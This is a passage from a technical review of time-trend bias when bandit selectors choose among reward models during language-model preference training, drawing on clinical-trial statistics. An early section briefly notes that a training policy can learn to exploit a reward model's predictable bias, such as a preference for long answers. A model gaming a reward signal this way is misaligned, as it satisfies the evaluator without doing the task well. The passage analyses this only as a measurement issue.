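where $a_j$ is the evaluator that the selector used in round $j$. The whole sequence matters because it produced the current policy. This makes the task a reinforcement learning problem, in which each choice brings a reward now and also changes the situation in which later choices take place. A good selector might then accept a low reward for several batches to move the policy to a better place, which ordinary bandit algorithms don't plan for. Nguyen and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as an alternative way to select reward models, but expect it to bring substantial problems of optimization and stability.

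### What the robustness tests covered

Among published results, Nguyen and colleagues' noise test comes closest in name to a test of changing evaluators. They added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the reward models' scores to imitate scoring of unfamiliar answers. LASeR lost about a third as much accuracy as the fixed rotation.

The test shows that LASeR tolerates noise, which differs from drift in two ways. The strength of the noise stayed constant, so old evidence about a reward model never went out of date. A policy also can't exploit random noise, because nothing in an answer predicts which way its score will move, but it can learn to exploit a predictable bias, such as a reward model's bias toward long answers.

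It is also hard to tell how severe the noise was, because Nguyen and colleagues don't say how large the score differences usually were or how many labels the noise reversed. At a standard deviation of 0.3, noise would reverse the order of two answers about 41% of the time if their scores differ by 0.1, but less than 1% of the time if they differ by 1.

Their other tests also leave out drift. In one, they added irrelevant metrics to the pool, which were poor guides throughout, so the selector had to recognize constant faults. In another, they expanded the candidate set from four reward models to as many as eight, and accuracy hardly changed. They also tested trained policies on unfamiliar questions. Llama-3-8B trained on StrategyQA and MMLU with LASeR scored 69.26% on CommonsenseQA, against 67.59% with the leaderboard's top reward model. That is evidence about how well the finished policy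 generalizes, but not much about whether the selector kept up with changes during training.

Wu and Lu ran one check on whether a changing policy might need a more complicated description of uncertainty than the single bell curve BayesianRouter uses for each reward model. They compared it with a version that keeps ten separate estimates per reward model and picks one of the ten at random for each choice. Without the offline prior, the single curve did slightly better, at 74.37% against 74.15% on GSM8K and 56.64% against 56.43% on MMLU. The policy was changing in these runs, but neither version discards old evidence, so the comparison can't show how outdated evidence affects accuracy.

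A direct test would be to make one evaluator worse partway through training and measure how long the selector takes to detect the change. Taberner-Miller ran a test like this on a system that routes user requests among language models, lowering the quality of one model during deployment. This covers exogenous drift. Testing for endogenous drift would require several training runs that start from the same policy but differ in which evaluators are chosen early on.

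## How a time trend makes equal evaluators look unequal

When the general level of the selector reward changes during training, two equally good evaluators can appear to differ, and the size of this false difference depends on when the selector chose each one.

### The size of the bias

Let $\mu_i$ be the expected selector reward in round $i$, the same for every evaluator, and let $\pi_{k,i}$ be the allocation probability as before. Over many rounds, evaluator $k$ collects a total reward of about $\sum_i\pi_{k,i}\mu_i$ from about $\sum_i\pi_{k,i}$ uses. Its *pooled mean*, the total reward divided by the number of uses, tends to the ratio of these sums. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

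$$\frac{\sum_i\pi_{k,i}\,\mu_i}{\sum_i\pi_{k,i}}=\bar\mu+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi_k,\mu)}{\bar\pi_k}$$

where the bars mark averages over all rounds. The last term is the time-trend bias. It is positive for an evaluator that the selector favoured when rewards were high and negative for one that it favoured when they were low.

The bias is zero if either the reward level or the allocation stays constant. A constant 90/10 split causes no bias however steep the trend, because both evaluators then get the same mix of good and bad rounds. Changing the split during a trend causes bias even if someone scheduled the change before seeing any results.

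Suppose two equally good evaluators share 100 uses in each of two phases. Each succeeds 30% of the time in the first phase and 60% in the second. The selector splits the uses 50/50 in the first phase and 90/10 in the second.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 15 of 50 | 54 of 90 | 69 of 140 = 0.493 |
| Evaluator 2 | 15 of 50 | 6 of 10 | 21 of 60 = 0.35 |

The evaluators tie within each phase, yet evaluator 1 is ahead by 0.143 overall. In the formula, $\bar\mu$ is 0.45 and the covariance is 0.03 for evaluator 1 and −0.03 for evaluator 2. Dividing by their average shares, 0.7 and 0.3, puts evaluator 1 about 0.04 above the common average and evaluator 2 0.10 below it. Evaluator 2 has the larger error because it was used less often, so its covariance is divided by a smaller share.

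At the 5% level, the usual test for a difference between two proportions would show a significant difference between these evaluators in about 48% of such runs. More data would make this worse. With ten times as many uses in each phase, the gap would still be 0.143 but the margin of error would be about a third as large, so the test would almost always show a difference.

The formula also covers endogenous drift, where the reward level in round $i$ can depend on every earlier choice, provided that the level in that round is the same whichever evaluator the selector picks. For a selector such as LinUCB, whose allocation probabilities are all 0 or 1, the covariance is between the actual choices and the reward level.

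### Early leaders under rising and falling trends

The two-phase example assumed a given split, but a selector sets the split from its own averages, so a biased average also affects later choices. Suppose evaluators 1 and 2 are again equal and label 50 batches each in the first phase, where the expected success rate is 50%. By luck, evaluator 1 succeeds 26 times and evaluator 2 succeeds 24 times. From then on, the selector gives 90 of every 100 batches to whichever evaluator has the higher average, and the results match the expected rate exactly. The table gives the running averages of evaluators 1 and 2, in that order.

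| After phase | Rate rises: 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | Rate stays at 0.5 | Rate falls: 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.57, 0.50 | 0.51, 0.48 | 0.44, 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.62, 0.53 | 0.50, 0.49 | 0.43, 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.67, 0.56 | 0.50, 0.49 | 0.35, 0.36 |

When the rate is constant, the chance lead shrinks as results accumulate. When the rate rises, the leader gets most of the new, better results, so its lead grows from 0.04 to 0.11 and it keeps its 90% share. When the rate falls, the leader gets most of the new, worse results, while the other evaluator's average still comes mostly from earlier, better ones, so the two evaluators swap places after every phase.

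A rising trend can therefore hide a real improvement. If evaluator 2 became perfect in the second phase of the rising case, it would succeed in all ten of its batches, but its average would be 34 out of 60, or 0.567, still below evaluator 1's 0.571. The selector would therefore not switch for another phase.

Simulated trials suggest that this entrenchment matters less when one option is clearly better from the start. *The Effect of Population Drift on Adaptively Randomized Trials* (Cook, 2007) simulated trials of two treatments with 500 patients under Thompson's rule, with no early stopping. In one scenario, the success rates rose from 30% to 40% on one treatment and from 40% to 50% on the other. On average, 216.9 patients recovered, compared with 216.4 when the rates stayed at their average values and 200 under equal randomization. When the trend was reversed, an average of 215.6 recovered.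 The better treatment led by ten percentage points throughout, and over 500 patients the rule usually found it whatever the trend.

Results were worse when the treatments' ranking changed partway through the trial. In another of Cook's scenarios, one treatment's success rate stayed at 40% while the other's jumped from 30% to 50%. When the jump came 40% of the way through the trial, adaptive randomization produced 206.2 successes and equal randomization 205. Always giving the treatment that was better at the time would have produced 230. When the jump came at the very start, the adaptive rule gained about 16 successes over equal randomization. Cook correctly emphasizes that the adaptive rule never did worse than equal randomization in these scenarios, but with the later jump, evidence from before the change removed nearly all of its advantage.

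### A bias that needs no trend

Adaptive sampling distorts averages even when nothing drifts. Robertson and colleagues distinguish bias caused by a trial's own adaptations from bias caused by outcomes changing over time.

The first kind appears in a case with three uses and two evaluators that each succeed half the time. The selector tries each evaluator once, then gives the third use to the one that did better, tossing a coin if they tied. Averaged over repeated runs, evaluator 1's observed success rate is 0.4375, although its true rate is 0.5. After a success, it usually gets another use, which on average pulls its observed rate back toward 0.5. After a failure, it usually gets no further use, so its observed rate stays at 0.

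This bias affects both evaluators equally here, so the expected difference between them is zero. It also fades for any option the selector keeps using. Time-trend bias, by contrast, can raise one evaluator's average while lowering another's, and it persists however long the run lasts if the allocation keeps following the trend.

Averaging over many runs can hide time-trend bias completely. If two options are equal, each is equally likely to take the early lead. A rising trend then exaggerates the first option's results in half the runs and the second's in the other half. The average difference stays at zero, but the trend makes any single run more likely to end with a convincing false winner. Detecting the problem in simulations therefore requires counting false winners as well as reporting average bias.

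### False positives in simulated trials

In medicine, patient drift usually causes such trends. The lung-cancer trial BATTLE-1 recruited from 2006 to 2009, and its later patients included more smokers and more people who had already received the control treatment. Doctors may also get better at giving a treatment, or standard care may change.

Thall, Fox and Wathen (2014) measured both false winners and average bias in *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*. They simulated trials of up to 200 patients with two treatments and ran each design 10,000 times. Three designs used Thompson's rule or the milder variants from the background section, in which a smaller exponent $c$ keeps the allocation closer to equal. The simulation checked these trials after every patient and stopped them once the probability that one treatment was better passed 99%. Two comparison designs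 used equal randomization, one with the same check after every patient and one with checks only after 50, 100, 150 and 200 patients.

In the drift scenario, both success rates rose steadily, by 20 percentage points over 200 patients. The first two columns give the false positive rate when both treatments started with a 25% success rate. The last two show how far the trial overestimated the difference when the second treatment was really 10 percentage points better.

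| Design | False positives, no drift | False positives, drift | Overestimate, no drift | Overestimate, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's rule | 18% | 36% | 0.052 | 0.080 |
| $c=1/2$ | 24% | 32% | 0.058 | 0.075 |
| $c$ grows from 0 to 1/2 | 25% | 28% | 0.063 | 0.073 |
| Equal, continuous checks | 24% | 25% | 0.064 | 0.058 |
| Equal, four checks | 5% | 8% | 0.017 | 0.019 |

Continuous checking causes most of the errors in the columns without drift, since they also occur under equal randomization. A trial that may stop after any patient has many chances to stop on a lucky streak. The effect of drift is the change from one column to the next, and it is larger when the adaptation is stronger. False positives rose by 18 points under Thompson's rule, by 8 with $c=1/2$ and by 3 with the mildest rule. The small rise in the last row can't come from a changing allocation, because that design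 kept the split equal. It may occur because outcomes vary more when success rates are closer to one half.

When the two treatments were equal, drift doubled the false positives under Thompson's rule, but the average bias in the estimated difference was zero with or without drift. Without drift, each treatment's estimated success rate was too low, at 22.2% instead of 25%, as the three-use example predicts. When the second treatment was ten points better, drift barely changed how often the rule gave the worse one at least 20 more patients than the better one, which happened in 13.8% of trials without drift and 14.5% with it. This agrees with Cook's finding that a shared trend does little harm to the patients in a trial but can badly distort its conclusions.

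For a similar 200-patient design, Thall, Fox and Wathen (2015), in *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, also report that the overestimate of the treatment difference becomes much larger whether patients' prognosis improves or worsens. The covariance formula explains the larger overestimate when prognosis improves. When prognosis worsens, the formula implies that the better treatment will look less superior than it is, because it is used more in the later, worse period. Something else, perhaps early stopping, must account for the larger overestimate in that case.

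Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses*, removed early stopping to isolate the trend. Their main simulations had 100 patients in blocks of 10 or 20, two or three equal treatments, and a success rate that started at 30% and rose by up to 24 points. They compared a moderated version of Thompson sampling with three other rules:

- The *forward-looking Gittins index* (FLGI) plans for future patients as well as the current block, and comes close to maximizing the number of successes.
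- A controlled version of the FLGI also guarantees the control treatment a minimum share of patients.
- A rule called RSIHR, after its inventors' initials, minimizes failures for a given statistical precision.

Type I error became substantial for Thompson sampling and the FLGI when the rise was 8 points or more. It hardly changed for RSIHR or the controlled FLGI, even with the steepest trend. Villar and colleagues call RSIHR and the controlled FLGI power-oriented and the other two rules patient-benefit oriented, and say no one had previously reported this difference.

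Going by the covariance formula, RSIHR seems to be so stable because its allocation changes little between equal treatments, which keeps its covariance with any trend small. It gives the second of two treatments a share of $\sqrt{p_1}/(\sqrt{p_0}+\sqrt{p_1})$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the estimated success rates. If the treatments have succeeded in 15 of 50 and 20 of 50 patients, RSIHR gives the second a 54% share, while unmoderated Thompson sampling gives it about 85%.

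A second set of simulations modelled patient drift directly. Some patients had a 60% chance of success and the rest had a 30% chance. The first group's share rose from 50% to 95% over ten blocks of 20 patients, which raised the overall success rate from 45% to 58.5%. In a three-treatment trial, the FLGI's type I error rate reached about 17%, against a target of 5%.

Drift can also make a trial seem better at detecting real differences. In a two-treatment trial of 150 patients with success rates of 30% and 70%, the FLGI detected the difference 81% of the time without a trend and 98% of the time with a rise of 24 points. Villar and colleagues attribute a similar gain in a three-treatment trial to an overestimated treatment effect. The extra power comes from the same bias that produces false positives when treatments are equal.

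They conclude that only a large trend is a concern, and put the threshold at a change of more than 25% in the probability of success. This must mean a relative change, because a rise from 30% to 38%, which is a relative change of 27%, already caused trouble in their results. They also call for studies of old trial data to find out how large real trends are. Without such studies, the simulations show which rules are vulnerable but not how often dangerous trends occur in real trials.

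*A group sequential, response-adaptive design for randomized clinical trials* (Karrison, Huo and Chappell, 2003) describes an earlier design that changes the allocation only between groups of patients. The first group is split equally. After each group, the trial computes a z-value, the observed difference divided by its standard error. The split stays equal if the z-value is below 1, and increasingly favours the leading treatment as the z-value passes 1, 1.5 and 2. Villar and colleagues report that when all success rates rise by 12 points over such a trial with three interim analyses, a standard analysis has an "unacceptably high" type I error rate, and the most aggressive ratios do worst. Karrison and colleagues avoid this by comparing treatments within each group, where the allocation is constant.

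### Larger trials and steeper trends

A falling trend can be as misleading as a rising one. In *Optimizing a Bayesian hierarchical adaptive platform trial design for stroke patients*, Gao, Gajewski and colleagues (2022) simulated a proposed trial comparing standard medical care alone with standard care plus thrombectomy, the mechanical removal of a blood clot, in five groups of patients. The design has 10,000 patients, with a review of the allocation after every 2,500. If one treatment meets a criterion for superiority in a group, everyone who later joins that group receives it.

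Gao and colleagues set the thresholds to give a 5% type I error rate without drift. They made the odds of a good outcome fall over the four stages, so that a group ending with a 35% success rate started at about 53%. When allocation was adaptive and the analysis ignored time, they observed "a huge inflation in type 1 error". Adding a term for the time trend to the analysis brought the error rate below 7% with the same thresholds.

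This trial's size probably made the problem worse. A bias of a few percentage points is hard to distinguish from noise in 100 patients but can look statistically certain in thousands. The design could also change its allocation completely between stages, which allows a large covariance between allocation and the trend.

*COVID-19 pandemic surges can induce bias in trials using response adaptive randomization* (Yarnell, Fowler and colleagues, 2022) based its scenarios on data from New York, Spain and Italy, where death rates changed more sharply than in any earlier simulation of this problem. It simulated trials with four groups of patients and measured the bias in the odds ratio that compares deaths with and without a treatment. The bias ranged from 0.3% to 11%, and was largest when a surge coincided with an effective treatment and the analysis ignored time. However steep the trend, the bias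 is limited by how much the allocation changes. Even the largest bias was modest, and adjusting for time reduced it without adding false positives.

### Rescaling in LASeR

Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Wu and Lu measured time-trend bias in their selectors, so its size in practice is unknown, but their update rules allow some inferences.

LASeR meets the conditions for the bias because the level of its selector reward changes during training and it chooses reward models using an undiscounted record of past rewards. If every batch had the same context, LinUCB's prediction for a reward model would be that model's pooled mean reward, shrunk slightly toward zero.

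LASeR rescales rewards, turning those below the 20th percentile of earlier rewards into 0 and those above the 80th into 1, but this doesn't remove the trend. Suppose the rewards so far have risen evenly from −0.70 to −0.50. The percentiles are then −0.66 and −0.54, so a new batch at −0.50 scores 1 whichever reward model labelled it. While rewards keep rising, every new batch scores 1 because its reward is higher than all the earlier ones.

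A run of perfect scores can keep LinUCB on the first reward model it tries. Take identical contexts, an exploration constant $\alpha$ of 1 and no results at the start. An untried reward model has a prediction of 0 and a bonus of 1, which makes a score of 1. A reward model with $n$ perfect rewards has a score of

$$\frac{n}{n+1}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

This score is 1.21 after one batch, 1.25 after three and 1.09 after 99, and it never falls to 1, so the selector never tries another reward model while the trend lasts. If the first reward had been 0.5, the score would have dropped to 0.96 and the selector would have tried another model next.

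Now suppose the first pass over the data has 420 batches, about the number in LASeR's GSM8K experiments. Replacing the reference model at the end of the pass sends the raw reward back to −0.70, so the next batches score 0. After 21 zeros the leader's score falls just below 1, and the selector tries the other three reward models once each. They also get zeros, because the policy has just begun the new pass. Their scores fall to 0.71, so the leader, still at about 1, gets the next batch. The four equally good reward models now have very different records, because the leader labelled every batch of the good period and the selector tried the others only in a bad one.

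A steady fall in rewards would have the opposite effect. Every new batch would score 0, so all the predictions would stay at 0 and the selector would always pick the reward model with the largest bonus, which is the one it has used least. It would therefore spread its choices evenly, even if one reward model were clearly better. A curriculum that puts the hardest prompts last could cause such a fall.

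Real runs are less extreme. Batches vary in difficulty, so many rewards are below 1 even while the average rises. The contexts also differ, and LASeR starts $\boldsymbol{b}_k$ at random values. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that their selector kept using several reward models. But the rescaled reward can move across its whole range as the policy trains, which is a far larger change than any trend in the trial simulations.

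This mechanism may also help explain why Wu and Lu saw LinUCB collapse onto one reward model. They trained for a single pass with a fixed reference model, so the training loss fell without the resets that occur in LASeR. Wu and Lu suggest too few observations and similar contexts as causes, and these could produce the same collapse.

### Batch centring in BayesianRouter

BayesianRouter subtracts each pair's loss from the average loss of its batch before rescaling. If the typical loss falls from 0.70 to 0.50 during training, a pair's loss and its batch average both fall by 0.20, so the difference stays the same. Two equally good reward models that label pairs in the same batch therefore get the same reward on average, whether the batch comes early or late in training, and even if one labels many more of the pairs. This prevents a trend that affects all pairs alike from biasing the selector's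 record.

Centring can also make equally good reward models look unequal, because the batch average depends on which other models were in use. Suppose that reward models 1 and 2 always produce an average loss of 0.60 and reward model 3 produces 0.70. Early in training, models 1 and 3 each label half of every batch. The batch average is 0.65, so model 1 gets a reward of 0.05. The selector then replaces model 3 with model 2, which labels half of every batch alongside model 1. The average is now 0.60 and both get 0. If the two periods are equally long, model 1 ends with an average reward of 0.025 and model 2 with 0. Model 1 looks better only because the selector once used it alongside a worse model, and this can happen without any change in the general level of the loss.

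The remaining error in this example is a quarter of the real difference between good and bad reward models, so centring is still a large improvement when the general level moves much more than that. Centring also depends on mixing reward models within a batch. If one reward model labels every pair in a batch, its centred rewards average zero whether its labels are good or bad. LASeR uses one reward model per batch, so subtracting the batch average would remove both the trend and the selector's only information about the reward model.

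## Selection rules that withstand drift

Time-trend bias arises when the reward level and the allocation change together. A training run can't keep the reward level constant, so selectors guard against the bias by restricting the allocation, limiting how long old results count, or collecting comparisons that don't depend on the allocation. Clinical trialists developed most of the restrictions, and bandit theorists developed most of the methods for forgetting old results.

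### An equal start

Most response-adaptive trials split patients equally at first, in a stage called the *burn-in*, so that a few lucky results don't skew the allocation. *Informed Burn-In Decisions in RAR* (Pin, Baas and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a burn-in in 88% of such trials, often with no reason given for its length. A selector of evaluators could do the same by using each evaluator for a set number of batches before it starts to adapt.

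Trying each reward model on even one batch can keep the selector from locking onto one permanently. In the earlier LinUCB example with perfect scores, the selector stayed with the first reward model it tried for as long as rewards kept rising. If it had tried all four once, each would have had a score of 1.207. The score of the next one chosen would have risen to 1.25, then fallen to 1.205 after its eleventh perfect score, and the selector would have moved on to another, rotating slowly among the four.

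In *A burn-in(g) question*, Tang, Baas and colleagues (2025) calculated how burn-in length affects Thompson sampling with two treatments and up to 240 patients. With the usual tests, a longer burn-in reduced excess type I errors but did not reliably bring the error rate down to its target. Power and patient benefit were often highest at an intermediate length.

The right length depends partly on how hard the difference is to see. Pin and colleagues measure this by dividing the difference in success rates by its variability:

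$$\delta=\frac{|p_1-p_0|}{\sqrt{v_0+v_1}},\qquad v_k=p_k(1-p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the success rate of treatment $k$ and $v_k$ is the variance of a single outcome. Success rates of 70% and 90% give $\delta = 0.37$, while 40% and 60% give $\delta = 0.29$, so the second comparison needs a longer burn-in although both differences are 20 points. For the label accuracies of the two best reward models in Wu and Lu's replay, $\delta$ is 0.04, which is too small for any practical burn-in with equal allocation to separate them.

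Neither analysis includes a time trend, and starting with equal allocation gives little protection against one. The two-phase example had an equal first phase, yet its equally good evaluators still ended 0.143 apart. Burn-in results also come from an early policy. Another drawback is that poor evaluators label as many batches as good ones during the burn-in, and those labels shape the policy that every later evaluator will score.

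### Blocks with a fixed ratio

A stronger defence is to change the allocation only between blocks of patients and compare treatments only within each block, where the allocation can't follow the trend. Chandereng and Chappell (2019), in *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs*, simulated trials of 200 patients with different numbers of blocks. The table gives their results for the Thompson variant with $c=1/2$ and no early stopping. The last two columns come from the drift scenario, in which both success rates rose by 25 percentage points during the trial, with the better treatment 20 points ahead.

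| Blocks | False positives, no drift | False positives, drift | Power, drift | Extra patients on the better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal throughout) | 5% | 5% | 89% | 0 |
| 2 | 6% | 6% | 86% | 68 |
| 4 | 8% | 8% | 83% | 102 |
| 10 | 13% | 10% | 81% | 118 |
| 20 | 15% | 14% | 82% | 122 |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 32% | 124 |
| 200 (results pooled) | 7% | 14% | 90% | 125 |

Drift doubled the false positives in the last design, which changes the allocation after every patient and pools the results, but did not noticeably raise them in the blocked designs. With 10 or 20 blocks the error rate was high even without drift, so it must have another cause, perhaps the difficulty of estimating a separate level for each small block. Two-patient blocks waste most of the data, because a block in which both patients get the same treatment allows no comparison. The pooled design's 90% power is partly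 an artefact of overestimating the treatment difference by 7 points.

Chandereng and Chappell recommend two to five blocks. They also tested the milder square-root rule, RSIHR, and found false positive rates of 5% under drift for every number of blocks from 2 to 100. With RSIHR, two blocks seem to raise power from 81% to 89% compared with equal allocation. But the equal design used a different statistical test with a false positive rate of only 2%, so at least part of that gain comes from the test.

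When choosing evaluators, the selector would hold its allocation probabilities fixed for a block of batches. This protects the comparison of immediate rewards even when the drift is endogenous. An evaluator's label may change the policy that the next batch starts from, but it does not change any evaluator's chance of being chosen for that batch. Fixed probabilities do not protect against delayed effects. If one evaluator damages the policy and the selector reward falls ten batches later, the selector would attribute the drop to the evaluators in use at that time.

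LASeR uses one reward model per batch, so each block would have to span many batches. A reward model with a 5% chance of selection in each batch would be missing from 36% of 20-batch blocks. The designer can prevent this by fixing how many batches each reward model gets, for example 17, 1, 1 and 1 for four models, and shuffling their order. BayesianRouter updates its estimates only after each batch of 64 pairs, so each batch already resembles a small block. A reward model with a 5% share would label about three of those pairs and be missing from about 4% of batches. But BayesianRouter's probabilities also vary with the content of each pair, so a plain average within the batch would not be a fair comparison.

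Blocks make the selector slower to react. With blocks of 100 batches, the allocation can change only 12 times in a run of 1,250 batches, and an evaluator that fails early in a block keeps its share until the block ends.

### Allocation floors

An *allocation floor* is the minimum probability with which each option must be selected. Exp3 has a built-in floor of $\gamma/K$. A designer could add one to LinUCB by choosing an evaluator at random in 20% of batches, which would guarantee each of four evaluators at least a 5% chance.

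Based on the accuracies in Wu and Lu's replay, a 5% floor for each reward model would lower label accuracy by roughly 0.7 points. Always using the best reward model would give 87.65% correct labels. Giving it 85% of the pairs and each of the other three 5% would give 86.94%. The worst reward model accounts for 0.5 of the 0.7 points lost, so removing a clearly bad evaluator from the pool greatly reduces the accuracy lost to a floor.

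Trialists tend to set higher floors. *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials* (2025) advises combining a burn-in with limits on the allocation. Its example trial starts three treatments at 33.3% each and then lets none fall below 25%, so the best-performing treatment can never get more than half the patients.

A low floor does little to reduce time-trend bias. In the two-phase example, a 5% floor would still allow the allocation to move from 50/50 to 95/5, producing a false difference of 0.17. A 25% floor would limit the false difference to 0.08. A low floor mainly helps by keeping some current evidence coming in about every evaluator.

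### A protected control and a reference evaluator

Trials with several experimental treatments usually compare each one with the same control, so a rule that moves patients away from the control weakens every comparison. To remedy this, Villar and colleagues tested a controlled version of the forward-looking Gittins index (FLGI), which never gives the control a smaller share of patients than equal allocation would.

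They simulated 200 patients and three treatments, with the same patient drift as in their earlier simulation. One experimental treatment raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points, and the other was no better than the control. The analysis adjusted for each patient's prognosis.

| Rule | Patients on the better treatment | Power | Successes among 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 33% | 0.70 | 116.8 |
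| FLGI | 78% | 0.37 | 135.2 |
| FLGI with protected control | 56% | 0.77 | 126.3 |

The unprotected rule produced the most successes but had about half the power of equal allocation. The protected rule beat equal allocation on both successes and power. The number of patients on each treatment explains most of the difference in power. The variance of a difference between two averages is roughly proportional to $1/n_0+1/n_1$, where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of patients on the control and on the better treatment. Equal allocation puts about 67 patients on each, which gives 0.030. The protected rule keeps at least 67 on the control and puts 112 on the better treatment, which gives 0.024. The unprotected rule puts 156 on the better treatment and leaves about 22 for the control, which gives 0.052. The unprotected rule also overestimated the effect of the better treatment by a third on the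 log-odds scale, compared with 5% for the protected rule.

The equivalent in training is a *reference evaluator*, which the selector uses at a guaranteed rate throughout. Its results show how the overall level of the selector reward is changing, and every other evaluator can be compared with it over the same period.

Giving the reference a constant share of batches doesn't remove the bias from pooled averages. Suppose three equally good evaluators together label 90 batches in each of two phases, and their success rate is 30% in the first phase and 60% in the second. Each labels 30 batches in the first phase, but in the second the reference labels 30, the leader 54 and the third evaluator 6. Over both phases, the reference averages 45% and the leader 49%, even though they are equally good.

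Some trial rules instead give the control the same share of patients as the leading treatment. If the reference and the leader each label 40 batches in the second phase, both average 33 successes in 70 batches, or 0.47, and the false difference disappears. Villar and colleagues credit this matching with preserving both the type I error rate and power. It works in this example because both evaluators label the same mixture of batches from good and bad periods. The mixtures would no longer match exactly if a different evaluator took the lead.

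Matching can give the reference nearly half of all batches, so the reference must be a good evaluator, such as the one that did best on human labels before training. A rule in *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials* uses fewer batches on the reference by setting the control's share in proportion to the square root of the number of other treatments. With three other evaluators sharing the rest equally, the reference would get 37% of batches and each of the others 21%.

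Some bandit algorithms protect performance with a baseline instead of a guaranteed share. In *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026), each decision must have a higher expected reward than a baseline strategy would give. The algorithm doesn't have to keep using the baseline, so evidence about the baseline can still go out of date.

The analogy with a control arm is imperfect because a reference evaluator that labels a third of the data helps train the policy, whereas patients on a placebo rarely affect later patients. The policy may learn to agree with the reference, which lowers the training loss on the reference's labels. Comparing evaluators with the reference therefore corrects for changes that affect them all alike, but not for the advantage the reference gains from being used.

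### Scoring the same answers with every evaluator

Several evaluators can score the same answer from a language model, whereas a patient who receives one treatment can't also show what another would have done at that moment. *Parallel scoring* means running the evaluators that the selector did not choose on the same answers for comparison, while the policy still trains only on the chosen evaluator's labels.

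Every evaluator then judges the same version of the policy on equally difficult pairs, so the changing allocation can't bias the comparison. Almost all the extra computation comes from running the evaluators. A pair has only two possible labels, and both DPO losses can be computed from the same shift $m$, so the policy doesn't have to process the pair again for each evaluator.

Wu and Lu used parallel scoring in the replay variant that compared the chosen reward model's loss with the other models' losses. It improved both the labels and the trained policy.

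| Comparison group | Correct labels | AlpacaEval-2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four reward models | 87.72% | 56.50 | 68.46 |
| Random sample of three | 87.38% | 56.12 | 67.85 |
| None (ordinary reward) | 85.68% | 55.78 | 67.78 |

Parallel scoring gave about 60 more correct labels out of 2,939 than the ordinary reward, and a sample of three kept most of that gain. Sampling saves little with four reward models in the pool. A sample drawn from all four omits the chosen model a quarter of the time, and that model must then be called too, so each pair needs an average of 3.25 model calls instead of four. The saving would be much larger with a pool of 20, but Wu and Lu didn't test how well a small sample works there. They also didn't combine parallel scoring with the offline prior, which reached 88.23% without it.

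The computation needed to score every pair with every reward model grows in proportion to the number of models. Wu and Lu's main instruction-following run used about 20,000 prompts with four pairs each, which takes about 80,000 judgements if one reward model labels each pair. Using all four reward models would take about 320,000, which Wu and Lu call prohibitive. It need not require more memory, since any reward model the selector might choose has to be ready anyway. In their timing test with eight reward models, the models occupied seven of the eight processors whether the method chose one per pair or ran them all, but choosing one was substantially faster.

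A selector can score only some of the pairs in parallel. If all four reward models judged a random tenth of the pairs in the four-model run, the total would be 104,000 judgements, 30% more than with no parallel scoring. Over 100 batches, this would give 640 pairs judged by all four models, however unevenly the selector allocated the rest. The designer should draw the tenth at random rather than choose pairs on which the selector is unsure, because those pairs may not represent the others.

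Parallel scoring also reduces the number of human audits needed, since one audit label tests every evaluator that scored the pair. About 110 audits per model would be enough to distinguish the best and worst reward models in the replay. Auditing separate pairs for each of the four models would take 440 audits, but only 110 if all four scored the same pairs. Even fewer would be needed if the models tended to make mistakes on the same pairs.

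The comparison covers only the evaluators' scores for the answers, so it can't show what the policy would have learned from labels it didn't train on. To measure that, developers would have to copy the policy and train each copy with a different evaluator, as *RARE* did for two rubrics. If the reward is still the training loss, parallel scoring only gives a more precise measure of how well each evaluator agrees with the policy.

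### Bandit algorithms that forget

*Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) tested bandit algorithms that choose among reinforcement-learning agents with different step sizes. The agents' rewards change as they learn, and UCB's results showed that the usual assumption of fixed rewards can fail in such tasks. The regret-balancing algorithms D3RB and ED2RB did best of the six methods tested.

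Algorithms for changing rewards discard old results in one of several ways:

- A *sliding window* keeps only the last $W$ rounds.
- *Discounting* multiplies the weight of every past result by a constant slightly below 1 in each round. With a constant of 0.99, a result from 100 rounds ago has a weight of about 37%, and the total weight of all past rounds is about 100.
- *Restarts* erase the record at set intervals.
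- *Change detection* erases it when a statistical test finds that an option's rewards have shifted.

LinUCB needs little change to support discounting. Taberner-Miller, whose system routes user requests among language models, multiplies both $A_k$ and $\boldsymbol{b}_k$ by the same factor. While a model is idle, its prediction $A_k^{-1}\boldsymbol{b}_k$ stays the same, but its exploration bonus grows. The bonus is capped at about 14 times its normal size so that a long idle period can't cause an expensive model to be selected regardless of its price.

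Discounting would prevent the permanent exclusion in the earlier example, where reward model 2 had one bad batch and never labelled mathematics again because its competitor kept receiving 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, reward model 2's bonus grows from 0.58 to 0.76 over 54 batches. Its score then passes the leader's, and the selector tries it again.

Discounting old rewards can add little loss when conditions stay constant. *NCCL-BOT* (2026) tested this over 100 steps with a bandit that tunes communication between graphics processors. Under constant conditions, discounting raised the loss of a rule that favours options with high average rewards from 0.93% to 1.07%, relative to always using the best setting. When the best and worst settings swapped places halfway through another test, discounting cut that rule's loss from 31.6% to 6.0%. Ordinary UCB lost only 6.6% after the swap without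 discounting, so the value of discounting depends on how much the rule already explores.

### How fast to forget

A short memory makes estimates noisy because it leaves few results to average, while a long one biases them by including results that no longer apply. Suppose an evaluator's reward, relative to the others, drifts by 0.001 per batch, and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3. The table shows both kinds of error for a sliding window.

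| Window, in batches | Error from outdated results | Noise if the evaluator labels half the batches | Noise if it labels 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

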